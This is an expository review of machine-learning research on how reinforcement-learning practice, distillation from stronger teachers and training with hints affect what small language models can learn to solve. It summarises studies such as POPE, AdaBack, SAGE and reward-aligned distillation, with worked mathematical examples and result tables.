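The success with pairs suggests that a learner may be able to go beyond its base model by combining skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown puzzles, in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers. For example, to reach 14 from 3, 4 and 2, the player can calculate 3 × 4 + 2.

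Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters practised on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they could then solve about 70% of those with five numbers and over 40% of those with six. In another experiment, the researchers removed every training puzzle that called for one number divided by another plus a third, along with all its extensions to four numbers. The model learned to use the missing pattern anyway. The base model could already write expressions of that form, but they very rarely solved the puzzle it was working on, and practice mainly taught it when to use them.

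The models in this experiment were taught little. They received a small reward for using the right format and a larger one for a correct answer, and the researchers kept the patterns in the training puzzles about equally common. The component skills were the four operations of arithmetic, which the models had already seen in pre-training.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) also controlled the component skills. They invented thousands of people and wrote their biographies. Some questions needed only facts that a small model had memorised in training, others needed only facts supplied with the question, and the combined questions needed both. For example, to give the occupation of an editor's business partner, the model might have to read who the editor is, then remember who the partner is and what they do.

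When the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on combined questions with worked answers, it scored 90% on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on questions about relationships absent from its training questions. They then fine-tuned another copy on the two separate skills and let it practise combined questions, rewarding right answers. This copy scored more than twice as high on the unfamiliar relationships as one that studied worked answers to the same combined questions. Practice helped far less if the model had learned only one of the skills.

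Even when allowed 512 attempts, the copy that had learned both skills did much better after practice than before. The model that had begun with combined questions also improved with practice, but its advantage over its earlier self disappeared by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combinations when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only makes existing behaviour more reliable. Here a teacher had supplied both skills through about 90,000 worked answers, and the model may already have combined them too rarely for 512 attempts to show it.

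A learner that has the component skills still needs practice in combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to maintain lists and other data structures. Models that practised single insertions and deletions improved at those, but hardly improved at long sequences that mixed the two. Models that practised the mixed sequences improved at both the sequences and the single operations.

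A learner can sometimes write its own exercises with answers. In Shin, Chen and colleagues' *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a very small model learned to find its way through one room of a grid. A program then joined several rooms into a larger maze and combined the model's routes into an answer. The model trained on these answers and repeated the process with larger mazes, up to 13 rooms.

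The results depended heavily on the model's starting skill. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy in one room ended up averaging 81% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% ended up averaging 19%. Errors compound along a chain of rooms, so thirteen independent one-room routes would all be right about 92% of the time at the first model's starting accuracy and 5% at the second's.

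People also had to supply a correct way to divide each problem and join the answers. When the researchers tried the method on addition by putting blocks of digits side by side, 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 became 1160 + 2245 = 33105, which is wrong because the rule ignored the carried digit. The model got worse unless the program threw out such cases. Shin and colleagues also found that a short period of this training can get reinforcement learning started on tasks where direct attempts rarely succeed. Partial credit serves the same purpose in DELTA, but here the training uses examples that the learner partly made itself.

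### Losing the best answer

Practice can also destroy coverage the learner started with. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to give a best possible answer. They study REINFORCE, which makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward and is the basic algorithm behind GRPO.

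They prove that a model's chance of producing the best answer can collapse during training even as its average reward rises. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce that answer. If the aim is to get within ε of the highest possible reward, the number of attempts needed can grow during training to roughly *e* raised to the power 1/√ε, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.0001, that is *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The model eventually recovers, but only after at least that many updates, even with perfectly accurate gradients.

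An example with three possible answers shows how the decline begins. REINFORCE changes an answer's score by its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The best answer's reward is 0.32 above average, but its probability is only 0.05, so its score rises by 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016. The second-best answer has a probability of 0.70 and a reward 0.22 above average, so its score rises by 0.70 × 0.22 = 0.154.

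| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Good | 0.9 | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Bad | 0 | 25.0% | 19.6% |

The average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.73, while the best answer becomes rarer.

This theorem doesn't directly explain the crossing curves. If every answer is either right or wrong, the average reward on a problem equals the probability of a right answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. In ordinary RLVR, the losses must have another source, such as small samples or updates on one problem that change the weights the model uses for all the others. The theorem is more relevant to partial credit, where programs that pass most of the tests could crowd out the rare program that passes them all.

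A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve is too weak to protect the best answer. Huang and colleagues prove that resetting the reference to the latest version of the model, as the NVIDIA team did, avoids the collapse. A strong penalty then keeps each stage close to the last, but over many stages the model can still move far from the base model. The proof covers simplified models that keep their internal features fixed and learn only how to weight them.

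The amount of practice such an algorithm needs depends on the base model's coverage. A model with good coverage can learn efficiently, but the guarantee is of no practical use for a proof that the base model almost never writes.

### Solving an open problem

When a language model solves an open problem in mathematics, it produces knowledge that its teachers lacked. This doesn't show that the model learned without teachers, since its pre-training included a great deal of human mathematics. The new proof may combine known methods in a way that nobody had tried, much as the Countdown models combined familiar operations in a pattern missing from their training puzzles.

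Solving a problem after practice does not show that the practice was responsible, since the base model might have found the same proof with enough attempts. A researcher could test this by giving the base model the same problem, proof checker and number of attempts. The researcher could also check whether someone had already published the decisive step in a different context. A model may also find a proof without learning from it, since its weights may not change afterwards.

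AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case of learning alone, because no human games went into its training. The nearest equivalent in mathematics would be a program that started with only axioms and a proof checker. The checker could serve the same purpose as the rules of Go, but the program would also need problems at its own level. AlphaGo Zero got these by playing itself.

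## What does a student gain by imitating a stronger teacher?

A model that practises alone learns only from the solutions it finds, so it learns little or nothing from a problem it never solves. A stronger model can supply the missing solutions through distillation. In direct comparisons, distillation has raised small models' scores more than practice has, and it has sometimes let them solve problems that their base models failed hundreds of times. But a student can do worse by imitating its teacher if it takes up reasoning that it cannot finish.

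### Two forms of distillation

The simpler form trains the student on solutions that the teacher has already finished. For a problem *x* and a teacher's solution *y*₁, *y*₂, …, training minimises

−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

averaged over the teacher's solutions. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a person.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, give the score of each token as

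*A*ₜ = log[ π_T(*y*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / π(*y*ₜ|*s*ₜ) ],

where π_T is the teacher's policy and *s*ₜ is the problem together with the text so far. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. On average, the score is minus the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so training minimises

Σ KL( π(·|*s*ₜ) ‖ π_T(·|*s*ₜ) ),

averaged over the student's own attempts.

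Suppose the problem is to solve 3(*x* − 4) = 18. The teacher's solutions all multiply out the bracket correctly, giving 3*x* − 12 = 18 and then *x* = 10. The student sometimes writes 3*x* − 4 = 18. Training on the teacher's solutions makes the student more likely to write the 12, but never shows it what to do after writing the 4. When it makes that mistake again, it will probably carry on to 3*x* = 22. The simulated agent that starved after learning only from an expert's games had the same gap in its training.

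On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing, including its mistakes. Suppose the student writes a wrong digit, 4, to which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.01. That token scores log(0.01/0.3), or about −3.4, and training makes the mistake less likely. On the next line, the teacher may give the word "wait" a probability of 0.6, where the student gives it 0.01. If the student happens to write "wait", that token scores about +4.1, so the student learns to go back and check. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for many possible next tokens, and these can teach the correction even when the student doesn't write "wait".

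The scores also give the student something to learn from when every attempt fails and GRPO gives it nothing. But the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the owners of many commercial models do not release.

### Teaching compared with practice

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 contains one of the best-known comparisons between learning by practice and learning from a stronger model. The researchers trained a base model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates. They trained another model of the same size, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 finished answers, mostly from R1. This distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. It also led by 57.2% to 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 62.1% to 55.0%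 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned much of its own reasoning by reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between a small model's own practice and the results of a much larger model's practice. It shows that a small model can absorb reasoning that it did not discover in a long training run. This isn't evidence that reinforcement learning is a poor way to discover reasoning, since R1's skill came largely from it.

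The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practice, with on-policy distillation. The researchers applied each method to a copy of the same eight-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on finished answers from larger models.

| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
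| AIME 2024, one attempt | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, 64 attempts | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2025, 64 attempts | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Graphics-processor hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time spent training the teacher. The Qwen team also took the higher scores with 64 attempts as a sign that distillation had widened the range of problems the student could solve. That evidence is thin because each AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% on one year's exam is a single problem, as is the rise on the other year's.

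Yue and colleagues, whose main study found that practice narrows what a model can solve, have stronger evidence on this point. They compared a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on R1's answers. The distilled version solved a clearly larger share of problems at every number of attempts they tested, and they concluded that distillation had given it new reasoning patterns. However, they tested only one distilled model, and its 800,000 training examples contained much besides reasoning patterns.

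### Knowledge or reasoning patterns

A strong teacher's solution may contain a theorem the student lacks, and it may also show a useful way of working, such as trying a special case first or checking a result. (A student can also pick up traits nobody meant to teach, but that is a separate problem of control.) Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate knowledge from ways of working by building a student that received only the latter.

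Kim and colleagues gave a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training questions and discarded the questions it never got right. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then answered each remaining question eight times, and the smaller model trained on up to four of the correct answers. They reasoned that if a model can sometimes answer a question, it already has the knowledge it needs, so the teacher's answers could improve only how it reasoned. They compared this student with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's 800,000 answers.

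The reasoning-only student improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. But as the number of attempts grew, the base model caught up and in places overtook it, as happens after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model. On AIME 2025, it solved 21 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not raise its score.

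The two students also differed on the 18 MATH500 questions that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only student never solved seven of them, and DeepSeek's student never solved two. Chance probably accounts for some of those losses, as it may when models stop solving problems after practice.

Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation widens what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't isolate knowledge well enough to prove this. The students had different teachers, and the reasoning-only student was trained on at most 30,000 answers, about a twenty-seventh as many as DeepSeek's student. A fairer test would use the same teacher and the same number of answers, and vary only whether the base model could already solve the questions. The researchers also didn't identify any fact that DeepSeek's student had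 learned, but inferred new knowledge from the size of its training set.

The filter is also imperfect. A model that gets a question right once in 256 attempts may have used a clumsy method or guessed luckily, and it could still learn from the teacher's answer to apply a theorem it had never used on that question. On the other hand, the filter removed the hardest questions, where a better way of reasoning might have mattered most.

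The difficulty of the problems could therefore explain the result just as well as knowledge does. Chen, Zheng and colleagues widened a model's range without a teacher by training it only on problems it had just failed. Kim and colleagues' reasoning-only student may have failed to widen its range because all its lessons used problems it could already solve.

The experiment does show that better reasoning patterns can raise accuracy without new knowledge, and another of Kim and colleagues' results supports this. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on correct answers from a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, and it scored 74.2%, almost the same as that version's 74.8%. The reinforcement learning had used no solutions from a stronger model. The answers it produced were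 not longer than the base model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which researchers often count as signs of careful reasoning.

### Why expert solutions can be poor lessons

For the hardest problems, there may be no stronger model to learn from, only a human expert. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports that one solution from a specialist can cost more than $1,000, and that training a model directly on such solutions often makes it worse.

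Experts write for readers who can fill in gaps. A solution may say "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give the roots, or rely on an angle being acute without proving it. A student trained to imitate that text has to produce the result immediately after the words that introduce it, with no intermediate steps. The student has much the same problem as the parity learner that sees the label without the running parity. Expert solutions also leave out the false starts and checks that reasoning models use to find a solution.

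In Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), a method from Mendes and colleagues, the student rewrites each expert solution. A frozen copy of the student reads the problem and the expert's solution, then writes out a full solution that includes the missing steps. For an ordinary model, a careful prompt is enough. Reasoning models tend to mention the solution they have read and to stop checking their work, so for these the student and the copy write together. The student, which can't see the expert's solution, proposes each token, and the copy replaces any token whose probability under the copy is too low.

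The rewriting brings in a new fault. A model that has already seen a result may force its way there with a bad argument, and fine-tuning on that text would teach the student to do the same. Mendes and colleagues therefore use a third copy of the model, which sees only a list of the expert's intermediate results, such as key numbers and formulas. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next. At each token, training minimises

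KL(student ‖ copy with the full solution) − γ KL(student ‖ copy with the results only),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that at some point the copy with the full solution is equally likely to give a reason or to jump to the result, while the copy with only the results gives a reason 10% of the time and jumps 90% of the time. If γ is 0.5, the formula is at its lowest when the student gives a reason 90% of the time. The student thus learns what the expert's full reasoning adds to a bare list of results.

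Mendes and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 417 old AIME problems, each of which it had failed 32 times. DAIL raised its scores on all three sets of competition problems tested, and the gain grew with the number of attempts per problem. Training the model to imitate the expert solutions directly made it score lower than before training. Training it on solutions it wrote after seeing only the final answer also lowered its scores, so the expert's steps were necessary as well as the rewriting. GRPO on the same 417 problems lowered its pass@k too, apparently because the model learned too much from a few lucky successes.

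Models trained by plain imitation scored higher than DAIL's students on the training problems but lower on new ones. This suggests that the models trained by plain imitation had memorised the experts' leaps.

The method also works where no program can check the answer. Mendes and colleagues trained two reasoning models on 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions written by a coach of the American team. The trained models solved about as many competition problems as the untrained ones while writing half as much. Across all the experiments, pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, rose by up to 31%.

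These results bear on Kim and colleagues' question. Training a model on about 400 solutions to problems it had failed every time widened the range of problems it could solve, while training a smaller model on as many as 30,000 answers to problems already within its range did not. The models and training methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that the content of the training examples matters more than their number. They don't settle whether new knowledge or a new approach helped the model, since an expert's solution to a problem the model couldn't solve usually contains both.

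### When following the teacher lowers success

On-policy distillation assumes that a step the teacher would take is a good step for the student. Xu and colleagues point out that this depends on who has to finish the solution. Suppose a student can start a problem with a plain method, which it completes correctly 60% of the time, or with a substitution, which it completes correctly only 10% of the time. It picks the plain method 70% of the time, so it succeeds in 45% of its attempts. The teacher, which can carry out the substitution, picks it 80% of the time. If the student picks the substitution as often as the teacher does but still finishes the work itself, its success rate falls to 20%.

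Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *Q* be the student's chance of success after a given token when it writes the rest itself. As the student's next-token probabilities move slightly towards the teacher's, its expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of *A*ₜ and *Q*. If the teacher rates highly the tokens that the student is least able to follow up, the covariance is negative, and moving towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward. The proof holds the student's later steps fixed. In real training the teacher scores those steps too, so the student may eventually learn to finish the substitution, and the drop may be temporary.

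The same problem can arise after a mistake. Once the student has written 3*x* − 4 = 18, the line 3*x* = 22 follows correctly, so a teacher that just continues from the text may give it a high score and encourage the student in the middle of a wrong solution. In a successful attempt, the teacher may give low scores to a valid method it wouldn't have used.

A program that checks the final answer can help correct this. Xu and colleagues give a correction more weight when it agrees with the outcome, that is, when it raises the probability of a token in a successful attempt or lowers it in a failed one. Other corrections keep their direction but get less weight. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 42.7% on seven mathematics tests after standard on-policy distillation and 46.2% with the new weights, close to its teacher's 46.4%. For a student with four billion parameters, the average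 rose from 48.4% to 50.8%, though each of those figures comes from a single training run. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes among the attempts, the smaller student's average over three tests fell by 1.7 points, so part of the benefit came from matching the corrections to the right outcomes.

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use outcomes to decide how closely to follow the teacher on each problem. The student tries a problem four times, and the program calculates the correlation *c* between the correctness of the attempts and how strongly the teacher favours them over a reference model, which is the student before training. The student then learns to match a distribution proportional to

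π_T^(1+λ*c*) × π_ref^(−λ*c*),

with λ set to 0.25. If the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives one of them 80%, the student's target for that token is about 85% when *c* is 1 and 74% when *c* is −1. Even when outcomes go completely against the teacher, the student still moves towards it, only less far.

The average correlation was positive throughout training, so the teacher was usually a good guide, but the correlation was near zero or negative for a minority of problems. Some of that variation must be noise, since four attempts give only a rough estimate of a correlation. About 65% of the groups gave no estimate because the attempts were all correct or all wrong, and the method uses a fixed setting for these groups.

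A student can end up slightly better than the teacher it imitates. With Shi and colleagues' new method, a student the same size as its teacher averaged 66.4% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 64.2% for the teacher and 64.7% for a student trained with standard on-policy distillation. A smaller student improved from 50.9% to 53.3% with the new method but stayed well below the teacher.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a teacher can be of little use. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, they trained two students with the same teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model that averaged 65.2% on six sets of competition problems.

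| Average accuracy | Student with 1.7 billion parameters | Student with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 52.4% |
| Practice (GRPO) | 24.5% | 57.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 31.1% | 53.1% |
| Reward-aligned distillation | 39.1% | 59.8% |

The weaker student gained far more from the teacher than from practice. The stronger student gained almost nothing from standard distillation, and three other variants left it slightly worse than before training, although the teacher was still about 13 points ahead. Practice helped the stronger student more. Distillation may have failed to help because the remaining differences between this student and the teacher were largely stylistic, and a student can copy style without solving any more problems.

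Chen and colleagues' own method tests each piece of the teacher's advice before using it:

1. The student attempts some problems, and the teacher scores every token.
2. The program makes a temporary update to the student.
3. The updated student tries a fresh set of problems, and the program estimates which changes to its weights would raise its success rate.
4. The program gives each token's correction a weight between −1 and 1, according to whether following it would help or hurt.
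5. It discards the temporary update and trains the original student with the new weights.

A negative weight on a token trains the student away from the teacher's advice on that token. When Chen and colleagues ruled out negative weights by allowing only values from 0 to 1, the smaller student's accuracy on four of the tests fell from 32.7% to 25.0%. Shuffling the weights within each answer cut accuracy to 6.4%, so the benefit depended on which tokens received which weights.

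In this method, outcomes determine what the student should learn, and the teacher's scores add detail that a single reward for a whole answer lacks. For the stronger student, that detail added 2.5 points over practice alone, with the same number of attempts but nearly twice the training time. Xu, Shi, Chen and their colleagues all report average accuracy on single attempts. It is still unknown whether correcting a teacher's advice in this way widens the range of problems a student can solve, or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve.

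## Do hints leave a lasting ability once they are withdrawn?

Researchers have trained language models with hints, much as a tutor scaffolds a child's work so that the child can later manage alone. During training, the model sees part of a solution and has to finish the problem itself. It is then tested without hints. Researchers call the hints privileged information because the model has them only in training. In the experiments so far, some of the ability remains after the hints are withdrawn and extends to new problems, but the advantage over practice without hints is often small.

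### A hint and its solution

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a competition-style problem: find the sum of all whole-number bases *b* above 9 for which 17 in base *b* divides 97 in base *b*. They give hints of three strengths:

- **Weak:** rewrite both numbers as ordinary expressions in *b*, then turn the question into one about a simple linear expression.
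- **Medium:** combine the two expressions so that *b* cancels out.
- **Strong:** the numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Subtract 9 times the first from the second, then list the divisors of the constant that is left.

The solution follows quickly from the strong hint. Because 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the first number divides the second exactly when *b* + 7 divides 56. Since *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 is greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

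Without a hint, a model may misread 97 in base *b* and conclude that no base works. If all its attempts fail, the training method GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The hint makes success more likely, and the reward still depends only on the answer 70. But a model that succeeds after the strong hint has mostly practised listing divisors. Only a test without hints can show whether it has also learned to cancel *b*.

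### Problems that a model never solves

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set. It failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. For their main experiments, they collected 256 harder problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times.

Qu and colleagues first tried to make the model explore more widely on its own. One method added a reward for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The model's choices became increasingly random, and it solved about as few problems as with ordinary practice. Allowing larger updates after rare successes had a similar result. Qu and colleagues suggest that such an update makes the model's usual choices less likely but is too small to establish the new solution, so the model's choices become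 more random overall.

They also tried rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. This did worse than ordinary practice, and got worse as the number of attempts grew. If the success rate on a problem is zero, the chance of at least one success is also zero, so there is nothing to reinforce.

Adding easier problems did not help either. When the team mixed in 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time, it improved faster on the hard problems at first but soon stalled at a lower level than when it trained on the hard problems alone. The team attributes this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward, at the expense of everything else. In a small experiment with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning of the hard one, while a related problem, equally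 easy, delayed it much less.

### Starting from part of a human solution

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, uses human solutions as starting points:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers give the untrained model openings of different lengths from a human solution.
2. They keep the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
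3. The model practises on an equal mix of problems with the opening and the same problems without it. An instruction tells it to study the opening and continue from there.

The model is rewarded only for a correct final answer and is never trained to reproduce the human text. The table compares POPE with ordinary practice on the same hard problems and with fine-tuning on the complete human solutions. No model had hints during these tests.

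| | Hard training problems, 1 attempt | Hard training problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Practice alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Practice with openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% | 48.1% |

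On the hard problems, practice without hints produced most of the single-attempt improvement, raising the score from 0.6% to 13.6%. The openings had a larger effect on how many problems the model could solve at all. But the model had practised these problems, so it may partly have learned their answers. The AIME and HMMT (Harvard-MIT) competitions are better evidence because their problems were new to it. On HMMT, the openings added about seven points to single-attempt accuracy. The gain with 16 attempts was equivalent to about one problem on a test of 30.

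The openings helped more when easy problems made up most of the practice. When the practice included 1,000 easy problems, the model solved 2.2% of the hard ones in a single attempt after ordinary practice and 14.0% after practice with openings. Its HMMT score with 16 attempts was 60.1% after ordinary practice and 70.4% after practice with openings, but the scores on the easier AIME were almost the same.

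The untrained model could solve some of the hard problems, though rarely. It had failed each of them 128 times during selection, but when the researchers tested it again, it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 0.57%, the model's unrounded average on this set, would go unsolved in 128 attempts almost half the time.

### Why the ability transfers

Qu and colleagues explain why the model can later manage without the human opening, even though it never practises writing it. They divide a solution into reaching a promising point and finishing from there. At first the model cannot recognise a promising point, because it never succeeds from any. With the opening supplied, it learns to finish. When it then practises without the opening, it only needs to get near a similar point, because it can already do the rest.

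The model would still struggle to get near such a point if it had to reproduce the opening. But reasoning models often recheck earlier steps and start again. When they do this in attempts that include the opening, they pass through points they might also reach alone, so what they learn there is useful when they work without it.

The researchers tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to the opening. It solved more of the hard problems when it had the opening, but did worse without it. This supports their account, though a simpler explanation also fits. When a model restates the opening's ideas in an attempt that earns a reward, training makes those ideas more likely to appear. In the problem about bases, a model practises the step the hint supplied if it first works out again that 17 means *b* + 7, but not if it goes straight to the divisors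 of 56.

### Why copying the same solutions did worse

Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions made the model perform worse on both competitions than it had before training. Qu and colleagues report that many passes over the solutions made the model memorise them, and its attempts then varied too little for further practice to find anything new. With fewer passes, it did not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. They also fine-tuned it on the openings of the solutions followed by its own successful endings. This did less harm, but the model still performed worse than with practice alone. Reinforcement learning that started from this fine-tuned model solved hardly any more of the hard problems than ordinary practice did. Human solutions can still be useful training targets if a model first fills in the missing steps, as in Mendes and colleagues' method.

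Training a language model to copy another model's solutions can also harm it. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its average score on six mathematics tests fell from 65.8% to 41.5%. DeepSeek had greatly improved small open models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 of R1's answers. Liao's team used 15,000 problems, and their model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A small amount of copying may disrupt such a model's existing skills without teaching it enough to replace them.

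### Showing less as the student improves

POPE uses one fixed opening for each problem. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust the opening's length during training. Their method, AdaBack, reveals a random share of the solution. If it reveals 60% and at least half of the model's attempts succeed, the next share will be between 0% and 60%. Otherwise it will be between 60% and 100%. One time in ten, the model gets no help, so that it also practises under test conditions.

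Hints can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to reach a correct solution. If a solution has 16 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 65,536 tries. If it sees the first 15 steps, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last step, it can practise the last two, and so on back to the beginning.

Amani's team built an artificial task on this plan. The model receives 16 random bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It chooses the first bit of each pair freely. The second must be the parity of all the input bits and free choices up to that point, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If the input begins 1, 0, 1 and the model chooses 0, 1, 1, the correct second bits are 1, 0, 0. One wrong parity makes the whole answer wrong.

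A model with one billion parameters learned the format but not the rule from fine-tuning on 1,024 worked examples. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it then earned only the small reward for correct format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in fewer than 700 updates and could then do it without help.

Amani and colleagues argue that a partial solution lets the model experiment. It can try both values of the free bit after the same first 15 pairs and find that the correct parity flips. A fixed demonstration shows only one value. A parity learner that can choose its own questions has the same advantage.

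This is strong evidence that partial help can succeed where demonstrations followed by unaided practice fail, but it covers only that number of demonstrations and that amount of practice. Each parity depends on three bits (the previous parity, the new input bit and the free choice), so in theory a model could learn the rule from fine-tuning on enough examples. Unaided practice would also eventually find some correct answers by chance, but with 50 steps a random attempt would succeed only about once in 10¹⁵ tries.

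Adapting the help mainly saved time. An earlier method, R3, mixes starting points from the whole length of the solution and does not adjust to the model's results. On the parity task it reached 80% of the full reward, but only after more than 16,000 updates. On school mathematics problems, R3 scored slightly higher than AdaBack with the one-billion-parameter model (41.5% to 39.2%), but AdaBack led by one to two and a half points on two harder sets. AdaBack's rule resembles the one David Wood and his colleagues gave their tutors. In Smit's larger replication, the tutors' rule made no difference to the children.

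Access to solutions mattered far more than how the model used them. On the school problems, the same model reached 7.9% with reinforcement learning alone and 36.7% when demonstrations came first. Using AdaBack after the demonstrations raised this to 43.2%. AdaBack didn't improve models that could already solve nearly all their training problems.

### Hints written for the student

The opening of a solution may be a poor hint, because the difficult idea can come later. Liao's team proposes SAGE, a method in which the student model writes its own hints. When all the model's attempts at a problem fail, the program shows its current version a reference solution by DeepSeek-R1 and asks it for hints that do not reveal the answer. The model then tries the problem with a weak hint, and with stronger ones if it still fails.

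The best hint makes the problem neither too hard nor too easy, because GRPO learns only from a group that contains both successes and failures. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance of such a group is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ.

With eight attempts, this is about 8% when *p* is 1%, 99% when *p* is 50%, and 8% again when *p* is 99%.

A hint can also produce a mix of successful and failed attempts without teaching the student anything it can use alone. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a second model to write hints that improve the student's later performance without hints. This hint-writer is given the problem, one of the student's failed attempts and a reference solution. It writes four hints, and the student tries the problem eight times with each. The hint-writer's reward is higher if the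 attempts have mixed results and if the successful ones do not depend too much on the hint.

To measure this dependence, which they call hint reliance, Xia's team compares how likely a successful solution *y* is with and without the hint *h*:

log π(*y* | problem, *h*) − log π(*y* | problem).

Let ρ be the average of this difference over successful solutions. They prove that the student's success rate without the hint is at least its success rate with the hint times *e*^(−ρ). For example, if a student succeeds half the time with a hint, and each successful solution is ten times as likely with the hint as without it, the student must already succeed at least 5% of the time alone.

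The same theorem means that low reliance is impossible on the hardest problems. If a student succeeds half the time with a hint and once in a million attempts without it, its successful solutions must on average depend heavily on the hint. The theorem also describes the student when it is tested and does not predict what the student will learn. In training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution, which gives a practical score, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to it.

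The reliance score changed the hints. For a geometry problem about the path traced by an intersection point, the hint-writer trained with the score suggested in 18 words that the student describe the point with a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. A version trained without the score used 108 words to name the coordinates and set up the equations. The student succeeded 38% of the time with the longer hint and 13% with the shorter one, but students trained with the shorter style did better on tests without help.

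Both teams used the same training problems and tests, so the table combines their results. It gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests taken without hints.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Practice alone | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| Hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| Hints the student wrote itself | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
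| Hints from the trained hint-writer | 24.6% | 44.2% | not tested |

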